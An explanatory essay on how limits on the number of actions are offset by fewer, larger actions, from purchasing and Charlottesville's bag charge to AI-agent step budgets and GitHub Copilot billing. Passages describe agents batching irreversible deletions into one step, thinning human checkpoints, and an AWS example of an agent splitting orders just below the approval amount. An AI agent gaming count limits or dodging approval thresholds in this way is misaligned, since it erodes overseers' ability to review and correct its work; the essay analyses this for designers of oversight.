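# Meeting a limit on the number of actions by taking fewer, larger ones

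## What a limit on actions leaves free

A firm's purchasing department places 100 orders a day, each for one unit of stock. Management wants to slow the buying, so it limits the department to 10 orders a day. The department then places 10 orders of 10 units each. The number of orders falls by 90%, but the same 100 units reach the warehouse.

Consolidation, as this response may be called, means putting the same work into fewer, larger actions. Anyone who works under a limit on the number of actions can do it, because such a limit leaves the size of each action free. Examples come from household rubbish, government rule-making, arms treaties and, most recently, AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model decides what step to take next and then takes it. How much consolidation matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If management limited the number of purchases to reduce paperwork,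 the limit has still worked, but if it wanted staff to buy less, the limit has failed. If it wanted time to review purchases and correct them, it is probably worse off, since it now has 10 chances a day to step in instead of 100, and ten times as much money is spent at each one.

### Orders and caps

Management's instruction is a throttle order, an instruction to continue an activity at a lower rate. A halt order would stop the buying. A redirect order would give it a different aim, such as stocking a new product line. A reverse order would undo what the department has already done, by cancelling orders or sending goods back. People tend to confuse these when they talk of slowing something down. Under a throttle order, the department keeps buying the same goods from the same suppliers, so any mistake in what it buys also continues, at whatever rate the throttle permits. Often the reason for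 a throttle is to give someone time to decide whether to redirect or reverse the buying. The effect of consolidation on a later redirect or reverse order therefore matters at least as much as its effect on the day's total.

An order to slow down usually comes with a number, and the number can apply to different things. A count cap limits how many actions someone may take, in total or in a given period. A volume cap limits the total amount of work, money or effect, however many actions share it. Action size is how much work or effect one counted action carries, so that

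total work = number of actions × average action size.

A count cap, such as ten orders a day, doesn't limit total volume the way a volume cap of ten thousand dollars a day does. Under a count cap alone, total work falls only to the extent that larger actions don't make up for there being fewer of them.

The offset share measures how far it does make up the difference:

offset share = 1 − (percentage fall in total work ÷ percentage fall in count).

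The purchasing department cut its number of orders by 90% but did not reduce the total, so its offset share is 100%. If the total had fallen by 45%, the share would be 50%. If every order had stayed at one unit, the share would be zero.

### Count caps on AI agents

Engineers who run AI agents already use count caps routinely. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, part of a tutorial on writing policies for agents, introduces the setting max_tool_calls, which caps an agent's total number of tool calls, such as web searches or database queries. The example sets the cap at 3, and the fourth and fifth calls are denied. The developer's own application has to read the cap from a file and count the calls. To limit the rate of requests instead of the total, Microsoft offers a "token bucket", which holds at most three tokens. Each request uses one token, and one is added back every second. OpenAI's programming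 interface also has a max_tool_calls setting, which limits calls to built-in tools within one response.

A step budget caps the number of turns an AI agent may take in one task. According to *Observability and cost controls* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, an agent in AWS's managed environment gets 75 cycles of reasoning and action by default each time someone starts it. The defaults also include a one-hour time limit but no budget for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

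In all these settings, a call counts as one no matter what it carries. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* states that a request uses one unit of the limit whether it finishes in 50 milliseconds or runs for 90 seconds.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends rate limits because they cap the impact of an agent in a runaway loop, and it lists treating them only as a cost control among common mistakes. The argument holds for a loop because a looping agent repeats much the same call, each about as large as the last, so a cap on the number of calls is in effect a cap on the total. The argument weakens when the agent, or whoever designed its tools, can choose how much goes into a call, since one call may delete a single record or a whole table. The limit may also go unenforced, because the AWS gateway that counts requests lets them through when the rate-limit check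 fails. For that reason, AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

AWS's *Rate limit metrics* shows how to limit both the number of requests and their total size. In its example, each caller may make 300 requests and use 50,000 tokens a minute, and whichever limit the caller reaches first takes effect. At an average of about 167 tokens per request, the caller reaches both limits at the same time. A caller who combines requests into fewer, larger ones reaches the token limit first, and cannot avoid it by combining them further.

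AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends throttling ordinary traffic during sustained heavy use and cutting off a single runaway session.

### What larger actions do to losses

Consider again the department's 100 units a day, and suppose that each order fails independently with probability p and that a failed order loses everything in it. With 100 orders of one unit each, the expected loss (the average over many days) is 100 × p × 1 = 100p units a day. With 10 orders of ten units each, the expected loss is the same, 10 × p × 10 = 100p.

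The daily loss now varies much more around its average. The largest loss from a single failure rises from 1 unit to 10. The variance of the daily loss is the number of orders times the square of their size times p(1 − p), which is 100p(1 − p) for the small orders and 1,000p(1 − p) for the large ones. The standard deviation therefore rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

If p is 1%, the department loses one unit a day on average either way. With small orders, it loses nothing on about 37% of days, and the chance of losing ten units or more in one day is below one in ten million. With large orders, it loses nothing on about 90% of days and ten units or more on the rest. An observer also gets less warning with large orders. The chance of seeing no failure over a five-day week is 60%, compared with less than 1% with small orders. After a week without failures, the observer might well conclude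 that the process is sound.

Consolidation leaves expected damage unchanged only if damage grows in proportion to the size of the action, and often it grows faster. A factory can cover for one missing part from its spares, while ten missing parts may stop the line. If damage grows with the square of size, a failed ten-unit order does 100 times the damage of a failed one-unit order. Replacing 100 one-unit orders with 10 ten-unit orders, each with probability p of failing, then raises expected damage from 100p to 10 × p × 100 = 1,000p. If damage grows as size to the power a, expected damage is p times total work times size to the power a − 1, so consolidation raises expected damage when a is above 1 and lowers it when a is below 1. Damage can grow this slowly with size, since a supplier may charge about the same to correct a large order as a small one.

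The other assumptions may be wrong in either direction. Larger orders may fail more often because more can go wrong in each one. If each unit brings a 1% chance of an error that spoils the whole order, a ten-unit order fails 9.6% of the time, and the expected loss rises from 1 unit a day to about 9.6. Larger orders may instead fail less often, because a buyer with only 10 to place can read each one twice. It is also doubtful that orders fail independently. If 100 small orders all copy a wrong supplier code from one template, they will all go wrong, and dividing the work protects the firm only if someone notices the first failure and stops the rest.

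### How long a new instruction waits

Stopping the remaining work requires a checkpoint, a moment between actions when someone can inspect, stop or redirect the work. Suppose the 100 units of work fill a 24-hour day without gaps, all actions last equally long, and nobody can interrupt an action once it has begun. With 100 actions, each lasts 14.4 minutes. A redirect order that arrives at a random moment lands on average halfway through an action, so the average wait for the next checkpoint is 7.2 minutes and the longest is 14.4. With 10 actions, each lasts 144 minutes, so the average wait is 72 minutes and the longest is 144.

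Unequal actions make the average wait even longer, because a random moment is more likely to fall inside a long action than a short one. The average wait is the sum of the squared lengths divided by twice the length of the day. If nine of ten actions last one hour each and the tenth lasts fifteen, the average wait is (9 + 225) ÷ 48, or almost 4.9 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for ten equal actions. Both days have ten actions, so someone who watches only the count will miss the difference.

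The harm from consolidation depends largely on the assumption that nobody can interrupt an action. If someone can stop an action midway and keep the part already done, the wait shrinks to almost nothing at either size, and consolidation does no harm in that respect. Other actions are indivisible, so nobody can stop or undo part of one without losing or undoing the whole. Stopping an indivisible action midway loses half of its content on average, which is half a unit for a small action and five units for a large one. A reverse order placed afterwards has the same problem, because to take back one wrong unit from an indivisible order of ten, the firm also has to take back nine good ones.

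AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends that an AI agent pause for human approval before it writes to a database, sends an email or moves money, and warns against skipping the pause to save time when an action is hard or impossible to reverse. How much the pause helps depends on the size of the action being reviewed, since approving a ten-unit order approves all ten units at once.

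A buyer needs hardly more time to place a purchase order for ten units than for one, so, unlike in the 24-hour picture, there are gaps between orders and a new instruction need not wait. But larger orders commit the firm to more stock in advance. Suppose the warehouse uses stock steadily and each order arrives as the last one runs out. If an instruction to redirect comes at a random moment, the firm will have on average five units that it has bought and not yet used, compared with half a unit when it ordered one at a time.

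### Why a price per action works like a cap

Nobody has to forbid anything for consolidation to occur. A charge on each action is enough, and the arithmetic is more than a century old: Ford W. Harris worked it out in 1913 for the problem of how much stock to order at a time. Let D be the total amount that a firm needs over some period, K the fixed cost of placing one order whatever its size, h the cost of holding one unit in stock for the whole period, and s the size of an order. The firm places D/s orders, which cost KD/s. Its stock runs down evenly from s to zero, averages s/2, and costs hs/2 to hold. Larger orders lower the cost of ordering and raise the cost of holding, and the sum of the two is smallest at

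s = √(2KD/h).

Order size grows with the square root of K, the cost per order, so quadrupling K doubles the size of orders and halves their number. To cut the department's orders from 100 a day to 10 by a charge alone, management would have to raise K a hundredfold.

A cap also makes orders larger. If management allows n orders and the firm still needs D units, each order has to hold D/n units. A charge that brings the cost per order to hD/(2n²) would lead a cost-minimizing firm to choose the same size without a cap, so every binding cap has a corresponding charge with the same effect on action size. In the formula, only the holding cost h limits consolidation, so when h is close to zero, even a small charge produces very large actions.

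All this takes total work, D, as fixed, so the offset share is 100% by assumption. In practice, a charge on an activity usually makes people do a little less of it, and how much less has to be measured.

### Paying by the bag in Charlottesville

On July 1, 1992, Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging $0.80 for each 32-gallon bag or can of rubbish left at the kerb. Residents had previously paid for collection through city taxes, so an extra bag cost them nothing. In *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection*, Fullerton and Kinnaman (1994) weighed the rubbish of 75 households and counted their containers for four weeks in May and June, before the charge, and four weeks in September, after it. Because they recorded both measures, their data can distinguish a drop in the weight of rubbish from a drop in the number of containers.

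Containers fell from 0.73 per person a week to 0.46, a drop of 37%, while weight fell from 10.89 pounds to 9.37, a drop of 14%. The offset share is therefore 1 − 14/37, so fuller containers made up for about 62% of the cut in their number. The average container went from 14.79 pounds to 19.48. Packing containers fuller was already known as the Seattle Stomp, after one of the first cities to charge by the bag. It didn't help the cities, because collectors compact the rubbish anyway and the cost of a landfill depends on weight, or more exactly on compacted volume. Charging by weight, as some Dutch municipalities do, removes the reason to stomp.

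About a quarter of the households in the sample said they had made no attempt to reduce their rubbish. The weight of their rubbish barely fell, by 0.05 pounds per person a week, but the number of containers they used fell by 0.25 per person, close to the sample's average of 0.27.

Some of the weight that did disappear went into recycling, which rose by 16%, and some probably went into other people's dumpsters or onto the roadside. Fullerton and Kinnaman did not expect households to admit to dumping, so they inferred it when a household both reported reducing its rubbish by "other" means than recycling, composting or buying less packaging and put out no rubbish during the four weeks in September. Four households met both conditions. Spread over the whole sample, their missing rubbish came to 0.42 pounds per person a week, or 28% of the fall in weight. The estimate rises to 43% if households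 that put out nothing but did not report "other" means are included. *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag* (Fullerton and Kinnaman, 1996), the journal version of the study, gives the two figures as a range.

Unlike stomping, which consolidates rubbish into fewer counted bags, dumping takes rubbish out of the count altogether. Including dumped rubbish, the total fell by about 10% on the lower estimate of dumping. Fuller containers then account for about 62% of the cut in containers, dumping for another 10%, and a real fall in rubbish for about 27%. Roughly half of that real fall was a shift into recycling.

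The direction of the result seems safe, because the researchers weighed the rubbish themselves instead of asking people about it, and the rise in weight per container is statistically significant. The exact figure of 62% is less certain. Of 400 households that received a letter, 97 agreed to take part and 75 supplied complete data. Since the researchers left out student areas and apartment blocks, the sample was richer and better educated than the city. They had no comparison town without a charge. They also changed how they counted containers. Before the charge they estimated how many 32-gallon containers a household's rubbish would have filled, and afterwards they counted stickers, although several households put a sticker on something larger. This hardly weakens the offset share, because filling a bigger bin under one sticker is still a larger action. Fullerton and Kinnaman expected everyone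 to buy bigger bins in the long run, which would raise the share. They acknowledge that the dumping estimate is much weaker than the rest, because it depends on four households.

### Bunching, and the question of motive

When people respond to a limit, cases often pile up just on the permitted side of the threshold. Economists call this bunching and have studied it most closely in income tax. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, trace the use of bunching to measure responses to a 2010 paper by Saez. He estimated how strongly people respond to taxes from the excess of taxpayers around a "kink", an income above which each further dollar is taxed at a higher rate. Kleven and Waseem extended the method in 2013 to "notches", where the tax bill itself jumps, so that a person who earns one dollar more can end up with less. If nobody responded, the distribution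 of incomes would run smoothly past the threshold, so the height of the hump gives an estimate of the response.

Under a cap of 10 orders a day, the corresponding sign is a long run of days with exactly 10 orders. A limit on order size produces the opposite behaviour, with work split into smaller orders rather than merged as the purchasing department does. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the amount that needs approval, while nothing tracks the total against the budget. Its orders would cluster below that amount. AWS concludes that for AI agents, "any single measure leaves a way to exhaust a service without tripping a limit."

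A pile-up at the cap is good evidence that the cap changed what people did, but their reasons are hard to infer from it. The department may be evading the cap, if it knows that management wanted less buying and hides the volume in larger orders. An AI agent may be obeying literally, if its instructions give the number 10 without indicating its purpose. Often consolidation is just efficient. In Harris's formula, larger orders are the cheapest way to meet the same need once each order costs more, and a manager tired of processing invoices may have hoped for that result. The households that stomped on their rubbish broke no rule and paid for every sticker. An order book with 10 large entries a day looks the same whether the explanation is evasion, literal obedience or efficiency. A measure of total work is needed, besides the count, to determine whether activity really slowed. Distinguishing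 evasion from obedience requires some knowledge of what the department or the agent understood the cap to be for.

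## AI agents given a limited number of steps

An AI agent works in a loop. The model outputs an action, a program carries it out and gives the result back to the model as input, and the model outputs the next action. *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)* (Navid, 2025), a tutorial in Anthropic's developer documentation, uses such a loop to find which engineers had overspent a quarterly travel budget of $5,000. The program sends the question to Anthropic's model Claude. Each reply contains either a final answer, which ends the loop, or tool calls. The program runs all the calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to Claude.

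A step budget counts passes through the loop, each called a step or turn. In Navid's run, Claude requested a list of the engineering team in its first turn and the expense records of eight engineers in its second. Each turn counts as one step under a step budget. Microsoft's example policy limits tool calls instead, to three, so it would have allowed the team list and two of the expense records and refused the other six.

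A model can do much more in one step by writing code instead of calling tools one at a time. A few lines of code can delete every message in a mailbox, and the program that runs the agent still counts one step. In Anthropic's version, programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a script that calls the tools as it runs, so Claude doesn't have to read each result before the next call. Even calls that depend on each other can fit into one script. In Navid's example, an engineer's special budget needs to be looked up only if her expenses total more than $5,000. An agent that calls tools directly needs another turn for that look-up, but a script can add up the expenses, check the total and look up the budget if necessary.

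### Budgets in steps, calls and tokens

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents do when a limit applies to steps, to calls or to the amount of text they write. The team, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained two small versions of Alibaba's model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The agent handles everyday requests by writing blocks of Python code that operate the apps through API calls (requests from one program to another). It sees the output of each block before it writes the next.

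Under a step budget, each block of code counts as one step, whatever it does. An API-call budget counts every call the code makes, and a token budget counts everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Deleting 200 messages in a loop would therefore use one step, 200 API calls, or a few dozen tokens for the code plus those for the reasoning before it. Deleting 2,000 messages would use the same number of steps and tokens but 2,000 API calls, so only the API-call budget limits what such a loop can do.

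Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of budget and told it at every turn its total budget and how much of it remained. For the larger model, the step budgets in training ran from 10 to 29. Ten steps is very few, since an agent trained only to complete its tasks succeeded within that limit in about 1% of attempts.

The training was reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a score and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The researchers compared eleven ways of scoring. One gave 1 for success and 0 for failure and ignored the budget. The other ten took the budget into account in different ways:

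- Gate gives 1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else.
- Gate-Neg gives −1 to every attempt that exceeds the budget, even a successful one.
- Sigmoid-Gate subtracts more the further the agent overspends. If c is spending divided by budget, the deduction for c above 1 is 2σ(2(c − 1)) − 1, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A success that uses one and a half times the budget scores about 0.54, and one that uses twice the budget about 0.24.
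- Dual has a fixed penalty for going over and a further penalty that grows with the excess. The fixed part rises when the agent exceeds a given budget in more than 5% of attempts.

None of the eleven scores depends on how much a step contains. An agent with a limited number of steps can therefore put more into each one without lowering its score, as long as the task still succeeds.

Telling an untrained model its budget achieved little. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within the limit and the smaller one 19%. Training with the better budget-based scores raised both success within budget and compliance, the share of attempts that end within the limit when nobody cuts them off. Training on success alone left compliance weak. The improvement from budget-based training carried over to budgets not used in training and to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps.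 For step budgets, it also carried over to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

Gate-Neg generally had the best compliance, but its success within budget averaged 6 percentage points below the best method at each budget, compared with 2.9 points for Dual and 3.3 for Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty makes an agent hesitate near the limit. These rankings are uncertain because most of them rest on a single training run. When the researchers trained one weaker method three times, its results at intermediate budgets differed by about ten points. No method kept every attempt within budget, so a strict limit still needs a program to enforce it.

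### Agents told to batch their calls

The agents were told in their instructions that a block can hold several calls, so they did not have to discover this themselves. Agents with an API-call budget received different advice.

| | Instructions for a step budget | Instructions for an API-call budget |
|---|---|---|
| What uses up the budget | Each block of code | Each call, including look-ups in the documentation |
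| What is free | Reasoning, and further calls in the same block | Reasoning, plain code and extra turns |
| Advice on batching | Combine calls that don't need each other's results, since "making one call per step wastes budget" | No saving, since it "costs the same as spreading them out" |
| How to save | Start a new step only when a call needs an earlier result | Reuse earlier results and make no call "just in case" |

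The larger model trained on success alone made about one call per step at every step budget, although its instructions contained the same advice. The agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. These averages include failed attempts that ended within budget.

The offset share roughly measures how far batching made up for a tighter cap. If the agents used every step allowed, going from 32 steps to 10 cut the number of steps by 69% and the number of calls by about 62%, so larger steps made up for only about 10% of the cut. The agents probably left some of the 32 steps unused, since nine in ten attempts by the success-trained agent took 29 steps or fewer. If they used 20, the share would be about 23%. Both figures are far below the purchasing department's, which made up for its whole cut. The comparison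 is also crude because the attempts that ended within 10 steps were probably on easier tasks, which need fewer calls at any budget.

Agents on an API-call budget could not reduce the number of calls by regrouping them. The number they made rose sharply with task difficulty and changed comparatively little with budget size. Perhaps each task needs a certain number of calls, and once an agent has dropped the unnecessary ones, it has to make the rest or fail.

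It is hard to tell how much of the batching came from the instructions, because Lamb and colleagues never ran the experiment without the advice. They acknowledge that their results apply to the instructions and the training together. The study therefore does not show that an agent under a step budget will batch its actions without being told to. It does suggest that advice alone has little effect on agents trained only to succeed, and that agents use the advice once their training penalizes exceeding their budget. The study also does not cover agents that are told to limit their actions halfway through their work, since each agent knew its full budget from the first turn.

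### What batching saves

Engineers have good reasons to want larger steps even when nobody has told an agent to slow down. One is that the program sends the whole conversation back at every turn, so each result makes all later turns more expensive. In Navid's run, the turn that requested eight expense records took in about 2,500 tokens, and the next turn, which included those records, took in almost 52,000. If Claude had asked for one engineer's records at a time, the program would have sent the first engineer's records eight times, the second's seven times, and so on. Assuming the eight sets were about equally long, those turns would have taken in roughly 240,000 tokens instead of 54,000.

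A script can reduce token use further by adding up the expenses and returning only the totals. Navid says programmatic tool calling can save tokens and waiting time, and suggests it particularly for tools from other companies that return more data than the model needs.

Caps on tool calls also give engineers a reason to have agents take fewer, larger actions. Glean's *Agent execution limits*, from the documentation of a workplace AI assistant, describes a hard cap on the tool calls an agent can make in one run. An agent that makes one call for every record in a database risks hitting the cap, so Glean advises customers to batch records by time period, work from a downloaded file, or query a data warehouse in a single step. Charging per request, as GitHub does for its coding assistant Copilot, can also encourage fewer, larger requests.

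Glean gives four reasons for its cap: cost, the risk of running out of time, delay for users, and the errors that build up over a long chain of calls. A single well-written query helps with all four, so customers who follow Glean's advice to use one are not evading the cap. One query may also be more accurate than a few hundred separate look-ups, because the model has fewer chances to stray from the task.

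Most of Glean's suggestions also concern reading data, where larger steps carry little risk. If a query fetches the wrong thousand records, the agent has wasted some time but changed nothing that someone would need to restore, and it can run a better query. Glean separately limits the size of these reads by cutting off any result that is too long for the model.

### What a batch takes away

Batching matters more when the calls change something. One example from Lamb and colleagues is a training attempt in AppWorld in which the agent had two of its 15 steps left. In its reasoning, the agent wrote, "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step." It then put the operations into a single block, which left one step both to fix any errors and to report the task as finished.

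The instructions permitted this, because they told the agent to combine calls whenever none of them needed another's result. Deleting several messages usually meets that condition. But calls that don't need each other's results can still share a mistake. If the list of messages is wrong, an agent that deletes one and checks the result may notice in time to save the others, which it can't do if it deletes them all in one block.

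Every AppWorld agent also received general instructions to write small chunks of code and to make sure everything was working before any irreversible change. An agent can follow both instructions by checking its list of items to delete in one step and deleting them all in the next. It then checks the plan, but not the result of the first deletion before making the rest. Under a tight step limit, even checking the list uses a step the agent may need for something else.

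In a second environment, BabyAI, the loss of information is easier to see. The agent moves through a grid of rooms and can see only a small area in front of it. It can send several moves in one block, which counts as a single turn, but it learns nothing until the whole block is over. One unrecognized move cancels every move in the block, and the turn is still used up. The instructions recommended batching moves only when the agent was confident of the sequence. In one run with a limit of seven turns, the agent sent the whole seven-move trip to a second door as a single block and completed the task in four turns.

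Between steps, the model and possibly a person can check the results before the agent continues. At 1.9 calls per step, an agent makes 19 calls with 10 such checkpoints, about half as many as it would have if it made one call at a time. How much that matters depends on when the program running the agent checks the calls. The program can prevent a third deletion after the second goes wrong if it examines every call inside a block and can halt the block, but not if it checks only the output when the block ends. A programmer can also write a test into the script, for instance to delete one message, confirm that it was the right one and stop if it wasn't. Such a test catches only the mistakes someone anticipated, whereas a model or a person reading the result may notice others.

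People don't always review an agent's actions before it takes them. Glean lets customers schedule agents to run unattended. A scheduled run can change data only with tools that an administrator has cleared to work without a user's confirmation, and it fails if a tool needs approval. The administrator clears these tools in advance, without knowing how many records a later run will change.

Lamb and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about harm. They scored each attempt as a success or a failure, so an attempt that failed after deleting fifty messages counts the same as one that failed after deleting none. Their average number of calls per step doesn't separate calls that read data from calls that change it, and most of the extra batching may well have been harmless look-ups. The deletions come from one simulated training example, and the researchers do not report whether the agent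 picked the right items.

### Agents that finish early or run out

Many agents never come near their step limit. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. For example, another agent might report that a software release is working while the monitoring screen shows it failing, and the model has to find out which is true and repair the system. Most models were allowed 20 steps per task, while the reference solutions took about ten on average.

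Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 10.3 steps and rarely reached the limit. Raising the limit improved their results by less than two percentage points, so it gave them no reason to combine actions. Opus 5 passed only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 28.7%, but it averaged 26.1 steps, so it must have had a higher limit.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks when set to reason at length, mostly because it repeated the same tool calls. It passed 3.0% of tasks in that setting and 13.5% when set to reason less. AWS recommends rate limits for this kind of runaway loop, and the step limit was useful here because further repetition would have cost money and achieved nothing.

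Gemini 3.8 Flash did not make up for the steps it lost under a tighter cap. It passed 29.2% of tasks with 40 steps and 12.8% with 20, so halving the cap cut its successes by 56%. The loss was slightly more than proportional, presumably because a task that stops one step short of the end counts as a failure. Raising the cap from 40 steps to 60 added only 1.5 percentage points. Compared with the tight cap, a looser one also cut the cost per completed task by 21%.

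An agent that runs out of steps before finishing a task may already have edited files or taken a lock, which reserves a shared resource and keeps other agents out until someone releases it. Agents often leave such things unfinished even without a cap. Lai and colleagues found that all the models they tested failed at more than half of the closing actions, such as releasing a lock or handing a task to another agent. Even models that almost never ran out of steps failed this often, mostly because they left these actions out. A cap that ends a run in the middle also removes the chance to perform them, so whoever sets the cap has to provide for the clean-up.

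Agents may also keep running into a cap without learning a way around it. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods by which an agent improves its own written instructions after failures. One of the tests, MedAgentBench-v2, has agents work with patient records and allows eight actions per task. Running out of actions was the most common reason OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 failed this test, mainly on two types of task whose search results come in pages. None of the six methods taught the agents to avoid the problem. Before training, GPT-5.4 hit the limit in about 6 or 7 of 64 attempts, depending on the conditions of each method. After training, it hit the limit in 5 to 9 attempts, and the number fell under only one method.

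Lamb and colleagues' agents did learn to fit more into a step, but their training changed the model itself, whereas the methods in Moll and colleagues' study changed only the text the model reads. Lamb and colleagues' agents also had instructions on how to save steps and tools that made this possible. Lists in AppWorld come in pages too, but the agents have instructions to loop through the pages in code, so a search through ten pages can fit into a single step.

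## GitHub Copilot's charge per request, 2025 to 2026

For about a year GitHub, Microsoft's website for storing and developing code, charged for its coding assistant Copilot by counting users' requests, whereas a step budget counts an agent's actions. A request was any prompt that asked Copilot to do something, and prompts to the more powerful models counted as "premium requests". Each model had a multiplier, so one prompt to an expensive model could use up several premium requests.

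On June 18, 2025, GitHub began to enforce monthly allowances of premium requests on its paid plans (GitHub, 2025). The $10 Pro plan included 300 requests and the $39 Pro+ plan included 1,500. Further requests cost $0.04 each, but the default spending limit was $0, so users who kept that setting could not exceed their allowance. When they ran out, they lost access only to the better models and could continue with a basic one such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

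Copilot also includes a coding agent that works in the background, changing code to complete a task the user gives it and opening a draft pull request, a proposed set of changes for someone to review. From July 10, 2025, GitHub charged one premium request for each session of the agent, "regardless of how many files are modified or how complex the task is". It told customers they could delegate up to 20 times as many tasks within their allowance, which implies that some tasks had previously used about 20 requests. If larger tasks had used more requests, the old charge had at least roughly followed the amount of work. Longer sessions still cost more in minutes on GitHub Actions, the service that runs the agent.

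By April 2026, GitHub reported, a handful of requests under the flat charge commonly cost more to serve than the price of the customer's plan. If a handful means five and the plan is Pro, each request cost GitHub at least $2 on average, or 50 times the price of an extra request at a multiplier of 1. GitHub had recently added a weekly cap on tokens, which customers could reach before using all their premium requests.

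A week later, GitHub (2026) announced that it would stop charging by the request. It said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the difference. On June 1, 2026, it replaced premium requests with AI credits, which are worth one cent each and buy tokens at prices that vary by model. Individual customers with annual plans could keep the old billing until their plans expired.

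### Paying to correct the agent

Under request billing, GitHub charged for the prompts a user sent, but not for the tool calls or other steps Copilot took to carry them out. GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) introduced "real-time steering", which lets a user send the coding agent new instructions while it works. Each steering comment counted as another prompt and used one premium request, times the model's multiplier. Users therefore paid to redirect work as well as to order more of it, and the number of requests charged did not depend on how much the agent did in either case.

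A user could redirect the agent during a long session without much delay, because the agent adapts to a steering comment as soon as its current tool call ends. Even a session of several hours gave the user many chances to correct the agent, but the user had to pay for each correction.

Suppose a user has ten tasks and uses a model with a multiplier of 1. If the user starts a separate session for each task and makes five corrections, the work takes 15 requests and costs $0.60. Doing all ten tasks in one session without corrections takes one request and costs $0.04. Of the $0.56 saved, $0.36 comes from combining the tasks and $0.20 from leaving out the corrections. If the agent does the same work either way, the number of requests falls by 93% and the offset share is 100%.

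A programmer's time is worth far more than $0.56, so the money alone would hardly change anyone's habits. The monthly allowance could matter more, because a programmer who used 15 requests a day would exhaust the Pro plan's 300 in 20 working days. Putting each day's tasks into one session, with no follow-up corrections, would use only 20 requests in that time.

A single correction cost the same whether the user made it while the agent was working or after it had finished. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025), a comment that asks for changes after the agent has finished starts a new session, which also cost one request. But a user with five corrections could save them all for that one comment and pay for one request instead of five. By then the agent might have built a good deal of further work on the first mistake.

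The main version of the software was fairly safe in the meantime. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that the agent makes its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and that the user can discard them before they reach the main version. This makes it easy to throw away a whole session, however large. Keeping nine tasks and rejecting the tenth may be harder if the agent has changed the same files for several of them.

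### What charging by token changes

To compare the two kinds of billing, suppose each of the ten tasks makes the model read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000, and each correction adds 20,000 read and 2,000 written. These token counts are invented. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so a task costs $0.30 and a correction $0.06.

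| How the user arranges ten tasks | Premium requests | Cost by request | Cost by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sessions, five corrections | 15 | $0.60 | $3.30 |
| Ten sessions, no corrections | 10 | $0.40 | $3.00 |
| One session, five corrections | 6 | $0.24 | $3.30 |
| One session, no corrections | 1 | $0.04 | $3.00 |

With token billing, combining the tasks no longer saves anything in this example. In practice it could cost somewhat more, because the model rereads the earlier tasks in a long session, though stored text is billed at a twentieth of the normal price. It could also cost somewhat less, because ten separate sessions may each have to read the same files again.

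GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says that every steering message consumes credits, so corrections still cost money, but a correction can now save the user more than it costs. If a user notices halfway through a task that the agent is going wrong, a $0.06 correction prevents $0.15 of wasted work. Under request billing, GitHub kept that saving, because the agent's wasted work cost the user no extra requests.

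Token billing also limits the total amount of work. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the Pro plan now includes 1,500 credits a month, worth $15. That pays for five of these ten-task batches if none need corrections, however the user divides the tasks. The old allowance would have covered 300 batches, at one per session, if no other limit had applied.

A single session can still use up much of a month's credits. In July 2026 GitHub added an optional limit on the credits one session may use (*Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK*, 2026). When an unattended agent reaches the limit, it wraps up its work and reports this to the user. In an interactive session, Copilot asks the user to raise or adjust the limit, then continues from where it stopped. The limit is a volume cap that also creates a checkpoint, and GitHub recommends it especially for unattended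 automated work.

### Did the charge make sessions larger?

At least one user combined work because of the charge, though a single example doesn't show how common this was. In *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, the blogger incrementsofincrements advises readers to learn how premium requests work, because asking Claude Opus 4.5 to analyze 30 documents at once counted as one request. The blogger also recommends refining the prompt with a cheaper model first, to avoid using premium requests to stop the expensive model and adjust its instructions. The user then exercises control before the session starts instead of partway through. GitHub's rules allowed all this, and the blogger's task, finding out which of a project's software libraries needed an upgrade, would have suited batching even without the charge.

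Sessions could also have grown even without a charge per request, because agents became able to do more. When GitHub explained its rising costs in April 2026, it mentioned the rapid growth of Copilot's abilities and the spread of long, parallel sessions, but not users combining tasks to save requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) allows a partial comparison with Claude Code, a rival coding agent that Anthropic sells by subscription or by the token, not by the prompt. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly all percentiles below the 99th were about as stable.

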